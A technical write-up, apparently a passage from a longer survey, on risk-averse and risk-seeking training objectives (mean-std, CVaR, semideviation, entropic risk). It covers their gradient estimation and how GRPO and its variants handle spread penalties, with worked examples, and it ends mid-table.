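With normally distributed rewards, CVaR is a mean-std objective. Write $R=\mu+\sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable with density $\varphi$, and let $z_\alpha$ be the value that $Z$ falls below with probability $\alpha$. The average of $Z$ over that worst fraction is

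$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{z_\alpha}u\,\varphi(u)\,du=-\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

because the derivative of $\varphi(u)$ is $-u\,\varphi(u)$. Hence

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mu-\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\sigma.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$ we have $z_\alpha=-1.28$ and $\varphi(z_\alpha)=0.1755$, so the constant is 1.755. It is 0.80 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 2.06 at $\alpha=0.05$. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives the same result for losses, with the sign reversed, and formulas for other distributions such as the logistic and the Student-t.

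If rewards are roughly normal, a mean-std objective with $\lambda=1.755$ roughly equals CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, the average reward of the worst tenth of responses. The two objectives can differ widely for pass/fail rewards (1 or 0), which are far from normal. If a policy passes 90% of the time or less, its worst tenth consists entirely of failures, so its CVaR is zero. CVaR therefore gives the same score to a policy that passes 10% of the time and one that passes 80%, while the mean-std objective scores them at −0.43 and 0.10.

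### A better policy can get a lower score

Two policies are available for the same prompt. The idle policy always earns 0, and the long shot earns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The long shot never earns less than the idle policy and sometimes earns much more, so anyone who wants reward should choose it. Its mean is 1, its variance is $0.1\times10^2-1^2=9$, and its standard deviation is 3. With $\lambda=0.5$, its mean-std score is $1-0.5\times3=-0.5$, which is lower than the idle policy's score of 0, so the objective selects the idle policy.

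Measuring risk by the standard deviation penalizes unusually high rewards as well as low ones. The long shot, for example, would score higher if it never succeeded, because all of its spread comes from its successes.

Karl Borch, a Norwegian insurance theorist, argued from examples of this kind in 1969 that nobody could rationally choose by mean and variance alone. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate the argument with two lottery tickets, A and B. Each loses 5 half the time. Otherwise A pays 25 and B pays 45, so B is plainly better. A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, and B a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 25. Their mean-std scores are equal at $\lambda=1$, and the objective favours A at any larger $\lambda$.

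In a 1977 reply to Borch, David Baron argued that choosing by mean and variance is consistent with expected utility if the utility of a payoff $x$ is quadratic, $u(x)=2ax-x^2$. The average utility is then $2a\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2$, which depends only on the mean and the variance. But utility peaks at $x=a$ and falls as the payoff increases further. Johnstone and Lindley consider Borch's conclusion too strong, and Baron's reply does support mean-variance reasoning, but only when every payoff lies below the peak.

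There are several ways to repair the objective. Here is how some of them score the two policies.

| Objective | Idle policy | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-std, λ = 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × semideviation | 0 | 0.53 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × Gini deviation | 0 | 0.55 |
| Entropic risk, k = 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The semideviation is the closest substitute for the standard deviation. It counts only the shortfalls below the mean:

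$$\sigma_-=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[((\mu-R)^+)^2\big]}.$$

For the long shot, the shortfall is 1 with probability 0.9, so $\sigma_-$ is about 0.95. In *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999) prove that, for any $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, mean minus $\lambda\sigma_-$ never gives a higher score to the worse of two options when every risk-averse person who likes more reward would agree on which is worse. We call a value of $\lambda$ safe if it comes with this guarantee. In the simple case, some rewards rise and none fall. If the mean rises by $\delta$, no shortfall grows by more than $\delta$, so the semideviation can't grow by more than $\delta$, and with a weight of at most 1 the score can't fall. The standard deviation has no such limit, because raising the highest reward can add more to it than to the mean. In Tamar and colleagues' investment example, a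 policy trained on the mean-std objective avoided an asset because it occasionally paid very high returns, while a policy trained with the semideviation chose it.

CVaR never scores the idle policy above the long shot, but at $\alpha=0.1$ it scores them equally, because the worst tenth of outcomes is the same for both. Mixing CVaR with the mean gives the long shot the higher score. Entropic risk also scores the long shot higher, because raising any reward that has nonzero probability raises the score.

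Another fix is to keep the standard deviation but use a small $\lambda$. In the example, the long shot wins once $\lambda$ is below 1/3. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński give the general rule that if no option's highest reward lies more than $h$ standard deviations above its mean, any $\lambda$ below $1/h$ is safe. The long shot's prize is $(10-1)/3=3$ standard deviations above its mean, which gives 1/3 again. With symmetric rewards, any $\lambda$ below 1 is safe. The limit is stricter when success is rare. If the long shot succeeded 1% of the time, its prize would be almost 10 standard deviations above the mean, and $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.1 or less.

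Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, give a more general condition for penalties that, like the standard deviation, grow in proportion to the rewards. In terms of rewards, the penalty must never exceed the gap between the mean and the worst possible reward. The long shot's gap is 1 and its penalty at $\lambda=0.5$ is 1.5, so the objective violates the condition. If success can be arbitrarily rare, a standard-deviation penalty violates the condition for every positive $\lambda$.

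Under a mean-variance objective, increasing a prize can lower the score because it can also increase the variance. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) discusses a version due to Maccheroni and colleagues that prevents this by, in effect, ignoring the part of any payoff above a cap. As a result, increasing a prize that is already above the cap doesn't change the score.

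### Hard prompts with pass/fail rewards

Rare success is common in language-model training, where a hard mathematics problem may yield one correct answer in a hundred. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a success rate of $p$, the mean-std objective is

$$J_{\text{std}}(p)=p-\lambda\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

A higher success rate on a prompt is always better, so a sensible objective should rise with $p$ all the way from 0 to 1. This one first falls. Setting its derivative to zero gives $(1-2p)^2=1/(1+\lambda^2)$, so the lowest point is at

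$$p^*=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}\right).$$

At $\lambda=1$, the objective is lowest when the model solves a prompt about 14.6% of the time. Because training improves the policy in small steps, it pushes the success rate towards zero on a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, but towards 100% on one that it solves 20% of the time.

| λ | The score falls as p rises, up to | Success rate needed to beat certain failure |
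|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 20% |
| 1 | 14.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 80% |

A smaller $\lambda$ narrows the dip but never removes it, because near $p=0$ the standard deviation rises much faster than the mean. At a success rate of 1%, a small increase in that rate adds nearly five times as much to the standard deviation as to the mean.

The mean-variance objective behaves better here. It equals

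$$J_{\text{var}}(p)=p-\lambda p(1-p)=(1-\lambda)p+\lambda p^2,$$

which rises everywhere as long as $\lambda$ is at most 1. Above 1 it also has a dip, and at $\lambda=2$ the score falls until $p$ reaches 0.25. This threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. If a pass earned 10 instead of 1, the dip would appear at any $\lambda$ above 0.1. The Gini deviation of a pass/fail reward is also $p(1-p)$, so replacing the variance with it gives the same curve on the 0-to-1 scale and keeps the threshold at 1 on any other.

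With the semideviation, the objective becomes $p\,(1-\lambda\sqrt{1-p})$, which never falls as $p$ rises when $\lambda$ is at most 1. At $\lambda=1$, however, it is almost flat for hard prompts. Raising the success rate from 0 to 5% increases the objective by only about 0.001, so training barely rewards the model for starting to solve these prompts.

Ordinary training on average reward can get stuck on hard prompts too. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) shows that a policy certain of a wrong answer gets zero reward and no signal to move it away. The mean-std objective makes this worse because it adds a gradient that pushes nearby policies towards that point.

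*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) studies models that must answer within a fixed token budget and may run out before submitting anything. A correct answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs a penalty. When every attempt in a group fails, pass/fail rewards give no training signal. With the penalty, attempts that ran out of tokens score higher than wrong answers, so training favours not answering. In the experiments, the penalty led to longer responses, more responses that ran out of tokens and fewer correct submissions. Like a penalty on spread, this penalty on wrong answers makes a safe failure score higher than a risky attempt.

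### A measured trade: inspecting satellites

In *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Abdin (2026) measured how much average reward a mean-variance objective gives up and how much it reduces the spread. The study simulated a spacecraft that has 25 days to inspect satellites in low Earth orbit. The spacecraft starts at one of five targets, so it can make up to four inspections. A normal inspection earns the target's value, between 1 and 4. A high-risk inspection earns 2.5 more than the target's value with probability 0.85 and loses 8 with probability 0.15.

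For a target worth 2.5, the high-risk inspection has a mean reward of 3.05, compared with 2.5 for a normal one, so a risk-neutral planner should prefer the high-risk inspection. But its variance is about 21.5, so its mean-variance score on its own at $\lambda=0.1$ is 0.9, well below 2.5.

Abdin's planner learns 200 quantiles of the return distribution for each possible next target, then picks the target whose mean return minus $\lambda$ times the variance is highest. Abdin applied this score at each decision because planning methods usually rely on the later part of a best plan being the best plan from that point on, and the mean-variance objective lacks this property. The results are averages over three training runs, each tested on the same 4,000 scenarios.

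| λ | Mean return | Variance | Lower decile | Chance of a negative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

The lower decile is the return that a mission falls below one time in ten. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3 halved the variance and moved the lower decile from a loss to a clear gain, but lowered the mean return by about a quarter. The standard deviation fell from 6.5 to 4.5, and the mean return fell by about 1.1 points for each point of that reduction. The most cautious planner had a slightly lower mean return than one that chose targets at random (7.01), although random choice ended in a negative return 13.1% of the time.

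The penalty improved the worst outcomes here because only failed high-risk inspections produce negative returns, so avoiding spread also meant avoiding losses. Variance counts deviations on both sides of the mean, as Abdin notes, so the same penalty would do harm for the long shot, whose spread comes entirely from its successes.

The problem is small enough that Abdin could also work out the efficient frontier exactly, by listing every order of visits. At a variance of about 20, the frontier policy had a higher mean than the learned one, 7.07 against 6.66, but its lower decile was −2.49 and its return was negative 11.6% of the time. The two policies had nearly the same variance but very different worst cases, which Abdin attributes to the kind of variance each one minimised. The frontier used the variance pooled over all scenarios, which includes differences in average return between easy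 and hard ones. The learned planner penalised the variance of outcomes still possible from its current position, most of which came from high-risk inspections.

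## How is a model trained on a mean-and-spread objective?

Training on average reward is simple because each response contributes its own reward, whatever else the model might have written. The standard deviation isn't a sum of per-response scores. A response scoring 6 adds to the spread if the model's other responses mostly score 9, but reduces it if half score 2 and half score 10. The penalty for a response therefore depends on the whole policy and changes as the policy changes.

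### The gradient of the variance

Take a single prompt and write $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the direction in which to move the model's parameters $\theta$ to make response $y$ more likely. Because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the mean reward is

$$\nabla\mu=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y)=\mathbb{E}[r\,s].$$

One sampled response is enough for an estimate that is right on average: multiply its reward by its direction. The same trick works for the average squared reward, $M=\mathbb{E}[r^2]$, whose gradient is $\mathbb{E}[r^2s]$. Since the variance is $M-\mu^2$,

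$$\nabla\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}[r^2s]-2\mu\nabla\mu,\qquad \nabla\sigma=\frac{\nabla\sigma^2}{2\sigma}.$$

The term $\mu\nabla\mu$ is hard to estimate because it is a product of two averages. A single response gives $r$ as an estimate of $\mu$ and $rs$ as an estimate of $\nabla\mu$, but their product is $r^2s$, which averages to $\nabla M$. Substituting $r^2s$ for $\mu\nabla\mu$ in the formula leaves $-r^2s$, which on average is the gradient of $M$ with the wrong sign.

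The product of the two estimates is correct on average if they are independent, so one estimate has to use the reward of one response, and the other has to use a second response's reward times that second response's direction. This requirement is called double sampling. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) compares the problem to estimating a variance from a single observation, which is impossible for much the same reason.

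### Learning from one run at a time

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor wanted an agent to learn after every run, so they replaced the second sample with running estimates of the mean and variance. Their algorithm updates these estimates quickly and changes the policy slowly enough for the estimates to keep up. They prove that this two-time-scale method converges to a local optimum. A global optimum can't be expected in general, because earlier work had shown that many mean-variance problems are computationally intractable even when the environment is fully known.

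The paper lists the mean-std objective among its criteria but develops algorithms for two others: maximising the mean under a limit on the variance, and maximising the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. In a simulated investment problem, the agent could keep its money in a safe asset or lock some of it into a risky asset that might default. Training on the mean alone produced a risky policy that earned more than the variance-limited one. The policy trained on the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the risky asset.

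Two-time-scale methods are sensitive to the choice of step sizes, and their guarantees mostly concern what happens after infinitely many runs. To avoid both problems, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, used the identity

$$a^2=\max_u\,(2au-u^2),$$

where the best $u$ is $a$ itself. For a fixed $u$, the expression on the right is linear in $a$. With $a=\mu+\frac{1}{2\lambda}$, maximising $\mu-\lambda\sigma^2$ is the same as maximising

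$$2u\Big(\mu+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big)-u^2-M$$

over both the policy and $u$. No product of averages remains. After each run with return $R$, the algorithm moves $u$ towards $R+\frac{1}{2\lambda}$ and then updates the policy with weight $2uR-R^2$. The new variable is still a running estimate of the mean (plus a constant), so it must follow a moving policy as before, but Liu and colleagues could prove an error bound for a finite number of runs.

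By 2023, Luo and colleagues no longer saw double sampling as an obstacle when an agent can complete many runs before each update. They objected to the variance because it is sensitive to large returns. The gradient of their alternative, the Gini deviation, weights each run by the average absolute difference between its return and those of other runs. An outlier ten times as far from the other returns gets about ten times the weight, compared with about a hundred times under the variance.

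In 2025, Luo and colleagues compared nine measures of spread by building each into REINFORCE and PPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. They also corrected a bias in the 2023 gradient estimate. Measures based on variance made the updates unstable. The Gini deviation and the CVaR deviation (the mean minus CVaR) gave high returns at low risk most consistently, and the mean absolute deviation and semideviation were competitive. The experiments did not involve language models, so the ranking may not carry over to them.

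Many later methods train a second network to predict the variance, which adds computation and lets that network's errors affect the policy. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* replaces the second network with fluctuations in the agent's own value estimates. In a case study on superconductor manufacturing, this method reduced the standard deviation of returns by 63%. The fluctuations are an indirect measure of variance because value estimates also change when the agent hasn't learned enough yet.

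### Several responses to the same prompt

Methods such as GRPO already sample a group of $K$ responses per prompt, so double sampling costs them nothing extra. The average over all ordered pairs of different responses,

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}r_i\,r_j\,s_j,$$

is an estimate of $\mu\nabla\mu$ that is right on average. Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, and *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) uses one to estimate a more complicated product from triples of runs. Ordinary GRPO does something similar without any risk term. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that comparing each reward with the group average makes its gradient estimate a U-statistic over pairs.

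The number of responses needed for an unbiased estimate depends on the objective. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that $K$ responses are enough for any polynomial of degree up to $K$ in an answer's probability. A pass/fail reward with pass probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which has degree two, so two responses are enough. *OrderGrad* (2026) gives unbiased estimates for objectives built from ranked rewards, such as the average of the lower of two rewards. The Gini deviation fits this form because it is half the average gap between the higher and lower of two rewards.

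With pass/fail rewards, any estimate of the standard deviation from a finite group of responses is biased for at least some success rates $p$, because the expected value of anything computed from $K$ responses is a polynomial in $p$ and the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is not. Any estimate of its gradient is also biased for at least some success rates.

Some bias in the gradient may be acceptable. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) derives an unbiased gradient for training reasoning models on several moments (averages of powers) at once, provided the group is large enough. In practice, it uses a somewhat biased version because that version is less noisy.

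### Non-linear GRPO

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues gave a general recipe for such objectives in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (February 2026). They wanted to train models for best-of-N sampling, where the model writes $N$ responses and the user gets the one with the highest reward. The expected reward of the chosen response is not a simple average over the policy either.

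Their method replaces the objective with a linear approximation at the current policy. Suppose a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability moves from the current policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$. The first-order variation of an objective $J$, written $\frac{\delta J}{\delta\pi}$, is the function that satisfies

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}J[\pi+\varepsilon(\pi'-\pi)]\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\sum_y\frac{\delta J}{\delta\pi}(y)\,\big(\pi'(y)-\pi(y)\big).$$

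The variation measures how fast the objective rises as response $y$ becomes more likely. Adding the same constant to the variation for every response changes nothing, because probabilities sum to 1. When the objective is the mean reward, the variation is the reward itself.

Training then needs only one change to GRPO, which is to use the variation at each response in place of its reward. The program computes these variations from a group of the model's responses, treating the group as the whole policy, and recomputes them from new responses after each update.

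Takakura and colleagues mention CVaR and entropic risk as other possible uses but don't work out the standard deviation. The derivation is short. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability moves to a response with reward $r$, the mean changes at the rate $r-\mu$ and the average squared reward at the rate $r^2-M$. The variance therefore changes at the rate

$$r^2-M-2\mu(r-\mu)=(r-\mu)^2-\sigma^2.$$

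Dividing by $2\sigma$ gives the rate for the standard deviation, so the advantage for the mean-std objective is

$$A=(r-\mu)-\lambda\,\frac{(r-\mu)^2-\sigma^2}{2\sigma}.$$

The second term gives a bonus to a response whose reward is within one standard deviation of the mean and a penalty to one whose reward is further away, whether above or below. The mean-variance objective has $\lambda$ in place of $\lambda/(2\sigma)$, so the mean-std objective acts like a mean-variance objective whose weight varies by prompt and is larger when the spread is small.

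Takakura and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best policy when the objective is concave, meaning that a mixture of two policies scores at least as well as the average of their scores. Risk-averse objectives don't meet this condition. With $\lambda=1$, a policy that always earns 0 scores 0 and one that always earns 10 scores 10, but an even mixture of the two has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so it scores 0, below the average of 5. The method still runs on such objectives, as the paper notes, but it may settle on a poor local optimum. This happens in the previous section's pass/fail example, where training can push a success rate to either 0 or 100%.

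### Four rewards worked through

Suppose a group of four responses earns rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 12. The mean is 6, the variance is 14 and the standard deviation is about 3.74.

| Reward | Advantage at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −4.27 | −4.80 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.66 | 2.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.87 | 5.61 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.06 | −2.82 |

At $\lambda=1$ the ranking stays the same, but training also favours the average response, because making it more likely reduces the spread. At $\lambda=3$ training makes the best response less likely and the below-average one with reward 4 more likely. The best response's advantage becomes negative when $\lambda$ rises above about 2.04.

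The general pattern is easier to see with $z=(r-\mu)/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations by which a reward exceeds the mean. Then

$$\frac{A}{\sigma}=z-\frac{\lambda}{2}(z^2-1).$$

The advantage is a downward-opening parabola in $z$ with its peak at $z=1/\lambda$, so the most favoured responses are closer to average when the objective is more risk-averse. The advantage is positive for $z$ between $(1-\sqrt{1+\lambda^2})/\lambda$ and $(1+\sqrt{1+\lambda^2})/\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, this range is from 0.41 standard deviations below the mean to 2.41 above it. At $\lambda=3$, the upper limit is 1.39 above the mean, so the response with reward 12, which is 1.60 above, has a negative advantage.

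With pass/fail rewards and a success rate of $p$, the reward for a correct answer is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean. When $p$ is below 14.6%, the turning point from the previous section, this distance exceeds 2.41, so a correct answer has a negative advantage.

### A penalty that cancels itself

The penalty has no effect on GRPO training if a programmer adds it in the more obvious way, by subtracting $\lambda\sigma$ from every reward, where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. With $\lambda=1$, the rewards 2, 4, 6 and 12 become −1.74, 0.26, 2.26 and 8.26. GRPO then subtracts their average, 2.26, which gives advantages of −4, −2, 0 and 6, the same as without a penalty. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change this, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the standard deviation the same. The logged rewards would still include the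 penalty.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains what GRPO optimises when the reward of one response depends on the others in its group. The true gradient of the group's average reward adds a response's effect on its own reward to its effect on the others' rewards. In a group of $K$ responses, GRPO instead subtracts $1/(K-1)$ times the effect on the others, because their rewards enter the average that it deducts. GRPO therefore reinforces responses for lowering the others' rewards, hence the tournament in the title. If the whole group shares a penalty, a response's total effect on the other $K-1$ rewards is $K-1$ times its effect on its own, so the two terms cancel.

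Charging each response separately avoids full cancellation, but part of the penalty still disappears. The variance is half the average squared difference between two draws, so one could charge each response half its average squared difference from its groupmates. Gao and colleagues' result for symmetric pairwise terms shows that GRPO keeps only

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

of the intended weight. A programmer who sets $\lambda=1$ gets an effective weight of 0 in groups of two, 0.33 in groups of four and 0.43 in groups of eight, and never reaches 0.5.

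Non-linear GRPO does better with the mean-variance objective. It penalizes each response by its squared distance from the group mean, and the same theorem implies that a fraction $(K-2)/K$ of the penalty remains, which is half in groups of four and three quarters in groups of eight. Multiplying $\lambda$ by $K/(K-2)$ corrects this on average. No correction is possible in groups of two, because both responses are equally far from their mean.

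For rewards that no such multiplier can fix, Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits response $k$ with

$$A_k=K\big[\bar r(G)-\bar r(G\setminus k)\big],$$

where $\bar r(G)$ is the group's mean reward, including any penalty, and $\bar r(G\setminus k)$ is the mean recomputed as if the response weren't there. (Groups of two need a different baseline.) The expected update then follows the true gradient of the group's average reward. Applied to the shared penalty $\lambda\sigma$, it would train on the average standard deviation of groups of size $K$, which is somewhat smaller than that of the policy itself.

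Gao and colleagues tested their theory on the language model Qwen3.5-9B with rewards for diversity and for matching a target distribution, not with spread penalties. In one experiment, the model chose among four options of different quality and earned a bonus for answers that differed from others in the same group. With groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option whether the bonus weight was 0, 1 or 5. In another, the model had to reproduce the distribution of human answers to survey questions. GRPO with groups of two raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. In these experiments, the cancellation was large enough to defeat the purpose of the reward.

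### Small groups and a spread near zero

Computing the mean-std advantage from a small group's own mean and standard deviation also distorts the objective, sometimes for the better. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and $\lambda=1$. In a group of eight with one pass, the correct answer gets an advantage of −0.12, so training suppresses it. With two or more passes and at least one failure, the correct answers get positive advantages. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the update lowers the success rate only when it is already below about 4.2%, compared with 14.6% for the exact objective. In groups of six or fewer, training never suppresses a correct answer, because even a single pass is at least a sixth of the group, which is above 14.6%. Larger groups estimate the objective more accurately, so they bring back its tendency to lower the success rate on hard prompts.

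For best-of-N objectives, Takakura and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated variation shrinks at least as fast as the inverse of the group size. Their proof doesn't cover the standard deviation, whose gradient has $\sigma$ in the denominator and can grow without limit as the spread approaches zero.

If every reward in a group is identical, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Ordinary GRPO has the same problem when it divides by the group's standard deviation, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the convention of setting all the advantages to zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the DAPO method, which drops such groups instead.

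A small but nonzero spread is harmless in the mean-std formula if the mean and standard deviation come from the same group. For example, dividing the rewards 2, 4, 6 and 12 by 1,000 divides every advantage by 1,000. Estimating $\sigma$ from earlier batches is riskier. If the estimate has fallen to 0.01 and an answer then scores 1 below the mean, that answer's penalty term is around 50 at $\lambda=1$. A lower limit on the denominator prevents this.

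GRPO's optional division by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences in reward. Rewards of 7, 7, 7 and 7.001 give the same advantages as 7, 7, 7 and 8, even if the extra 0.001 is only noise in the reward model. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that earned a small extra reward for predictions. When every run in a group fails the task and only the extra reward differs between them, the division cancels the extra reward's coefficient, so reducing it has no effect. One training run collapsed even though its coefficient had fallen to about 0.068.

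### Tests on language models

The mean-std advantage is a derivation, and none of the experiments above trains a language model with it. The closest test is Takakura and colleagues' work on best-of-N sampling. The higher of two rewards equals their average plus half the gap between them, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(r_1,r_2)]=\mu+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|r_1-r_2|.$$

Best-of-two training is therefore a risk-seeking mean-and-spread objective that uses the Gini deviation with $\lambda=-1$. The risk-averse counterpart, with $\lambda=1$, maximises the lower of two rewards.

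In one experiment, Mistral 7B was trained with two conflicting rewards, one for responses of length near 50 and one for responses of length near 150. Ordinary GRPO on the average of the two rewards produced only medium-length responses. Non-linear GRPO, with groups of eight, produced both short and long ones, and the two lengths separated more sharply with a larger assumed $N$. In a second experiment, a 7B Alpaca model was trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. Non-linear GRPO gave better combinations of the two qualities than standard training when the user could pick the best of four responses, but not when there was only one response.

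These results show that researchers can deliberately change a language model's spread by modifying the reward in GRPO, though only in the risk-seeking direction. Others have used different objectives to train risk-averse language models. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) applied CVaR to RLHF. *RVPO* (2026) uses an explicit variance penalty, but on the variance between several goals for the same response.

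## Do common training methods for reasoning models already favour or avoid risk?

GRPO, which many developers use to train reasoning models, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This looks like a risk adjustment, because the Sharpe ratio from finance also divides by the standard deviation. But the gradient of the Sharpe ratio has two terms:

$$\nabla\frac{\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{\nabla\mu}{\sigma}-\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\nabla\sigma.$$

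Only the second term reduces the spread. GRPO has only the first term, because it treats $\sigma$ as a constant when computing an update. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore changes how much each prompt counts in training, but it doesn't penalise spread.

### What the division maximises

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out which objective GRPO climbs when rewards are pass/fail. If the model passes a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, the measured mean and standard deviation are close to their true values, so the average update is

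$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,s\right]=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $s$ is again the direction that makes a response more likely. The right-hand side is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, while REINFORCE, which doesn't divide, maximises the average of $p$.

The new function rises steadily from 0 to $\pi$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. On a single prompt it ranks policies as the success rate does, so unlike the mean-std objective, it can't prefer a policy that always fails to one that sometimes succeeds. Davis and Recht add that a model flexible enough to solve every prompt would reach the same result under either objective.

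The objectives differ when limited training forces a trade-off between prompts. Raising a success rate $p$ by one percentage point counts $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times as much as it does under REINFORCE. This weight is lowest, at 2, when the success rate is 50%, and it rises for very easy and very hard prompts, reaching 4.6 at 5% or 95% and about 10 at 1% or 99%.

These weights don't amount to a consistent attitude to risk. Of the steady and erratic agents from earlier, only the erratic one varies from attempt to attempt. If both average 90%, GRPO's objective is 2.83 for the steady agent and 2.50 for the erratic one. If both average 10%, the erratic agent scores higher, with 0.64 against 0.31, and at 50% they tie.

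Small groups weaken the effect. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group of eight are wrong about two times in three, and the prompt then produces no update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calculates that the average update for such a prompt is 54% of what the large-group formula predicts. The paper also uses solve rates measured for Llama-3.1-8B on the 215,608 problems in Big-Math. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation would raise the share of the training signal from prompts below 10% or above 90% success from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, which replaced the language model with one adjustable parameter per prompt, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

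### Dropping the division

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward but, unlike GRPO, does not then divide by the group's standard deviation. With pass/fail rewards it maximises the success rate, so it is risk-neutral. It also corrects GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers. GRPO averages the loss over a response's tokens, so it penalises each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long.

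*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the division inflates advantages in nearly unanimous groups at the expense of evenly split ones. This is true of individual answers. In a group of eight with one failure, the failed answer's advantage is −2.65 with the division and −0.875 without it. But an evenly split group still has the larger total effect. The absolute values of its advantages add up to 8 with the division, compared with 5.3 for the group with one failure. Without the division, the totals are 4 and 1.75, so dividing narrows the relative gap without reversing it.

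Ge and colleagues interpret dividing by the standard deviation of reward as an adaptive step size. Training can safely take longer steps where curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move, is low. They prove that, in a simplified model of the policy, a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times its reward variance. The division therefore lengthens steps on low-variance prompts, where curvature is also low. If gradients from different prompts don't interfere, the paper's convergence bound for GRPO is better than its bound for REINFORCE whenever the within-prompt standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over training.

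In their experiments, the benefit of dividing by each prompt's standard deviation depended on how much the prompts differed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, this method led by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones after 300 steps, though the lead later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that had already solved most of its training prompts, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by one shared value and not dividing gave results too close to tell apart over three runs.

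Both interpretations describe the same arithmetic. The arcsine formula identifies the objective, and the step-size argument explains why climbing it may be faster.

### Rewarding spread on purpose

Some researchers do change the attitude to risk deliberately, usually to encourage it. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a pretrained model already strongly prefers certain solutions. Ordinary training tends to sharpen those preferences, which raises the success rate on one attempt (pass@1) but can leave fewer problems solved in many attempts (pass@k). Their method, RS-GRPO, maximises the entropic objective on each prompt,

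$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big],$$

and needs only a new formula for the advantage:

$$A_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}-1\right).$$

Here $\beta$ controls risk sensitivity and is unrelated to the KL penalty. It is the earlier risk coefficient $k$ with the sign reversed, so a positive $\beta$ makes the objective risk-seeking. As $\beta$ grows, the objective approaches the highest reward the policy can get. In training, the average over the group replaces the expectation.

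We can see what $\beta$ does by comparing two groups of eight answers, one with a single correct answer and the other with a single wrong one.

| Training rule | Advantage of the only correct answer | Advantage of the only wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
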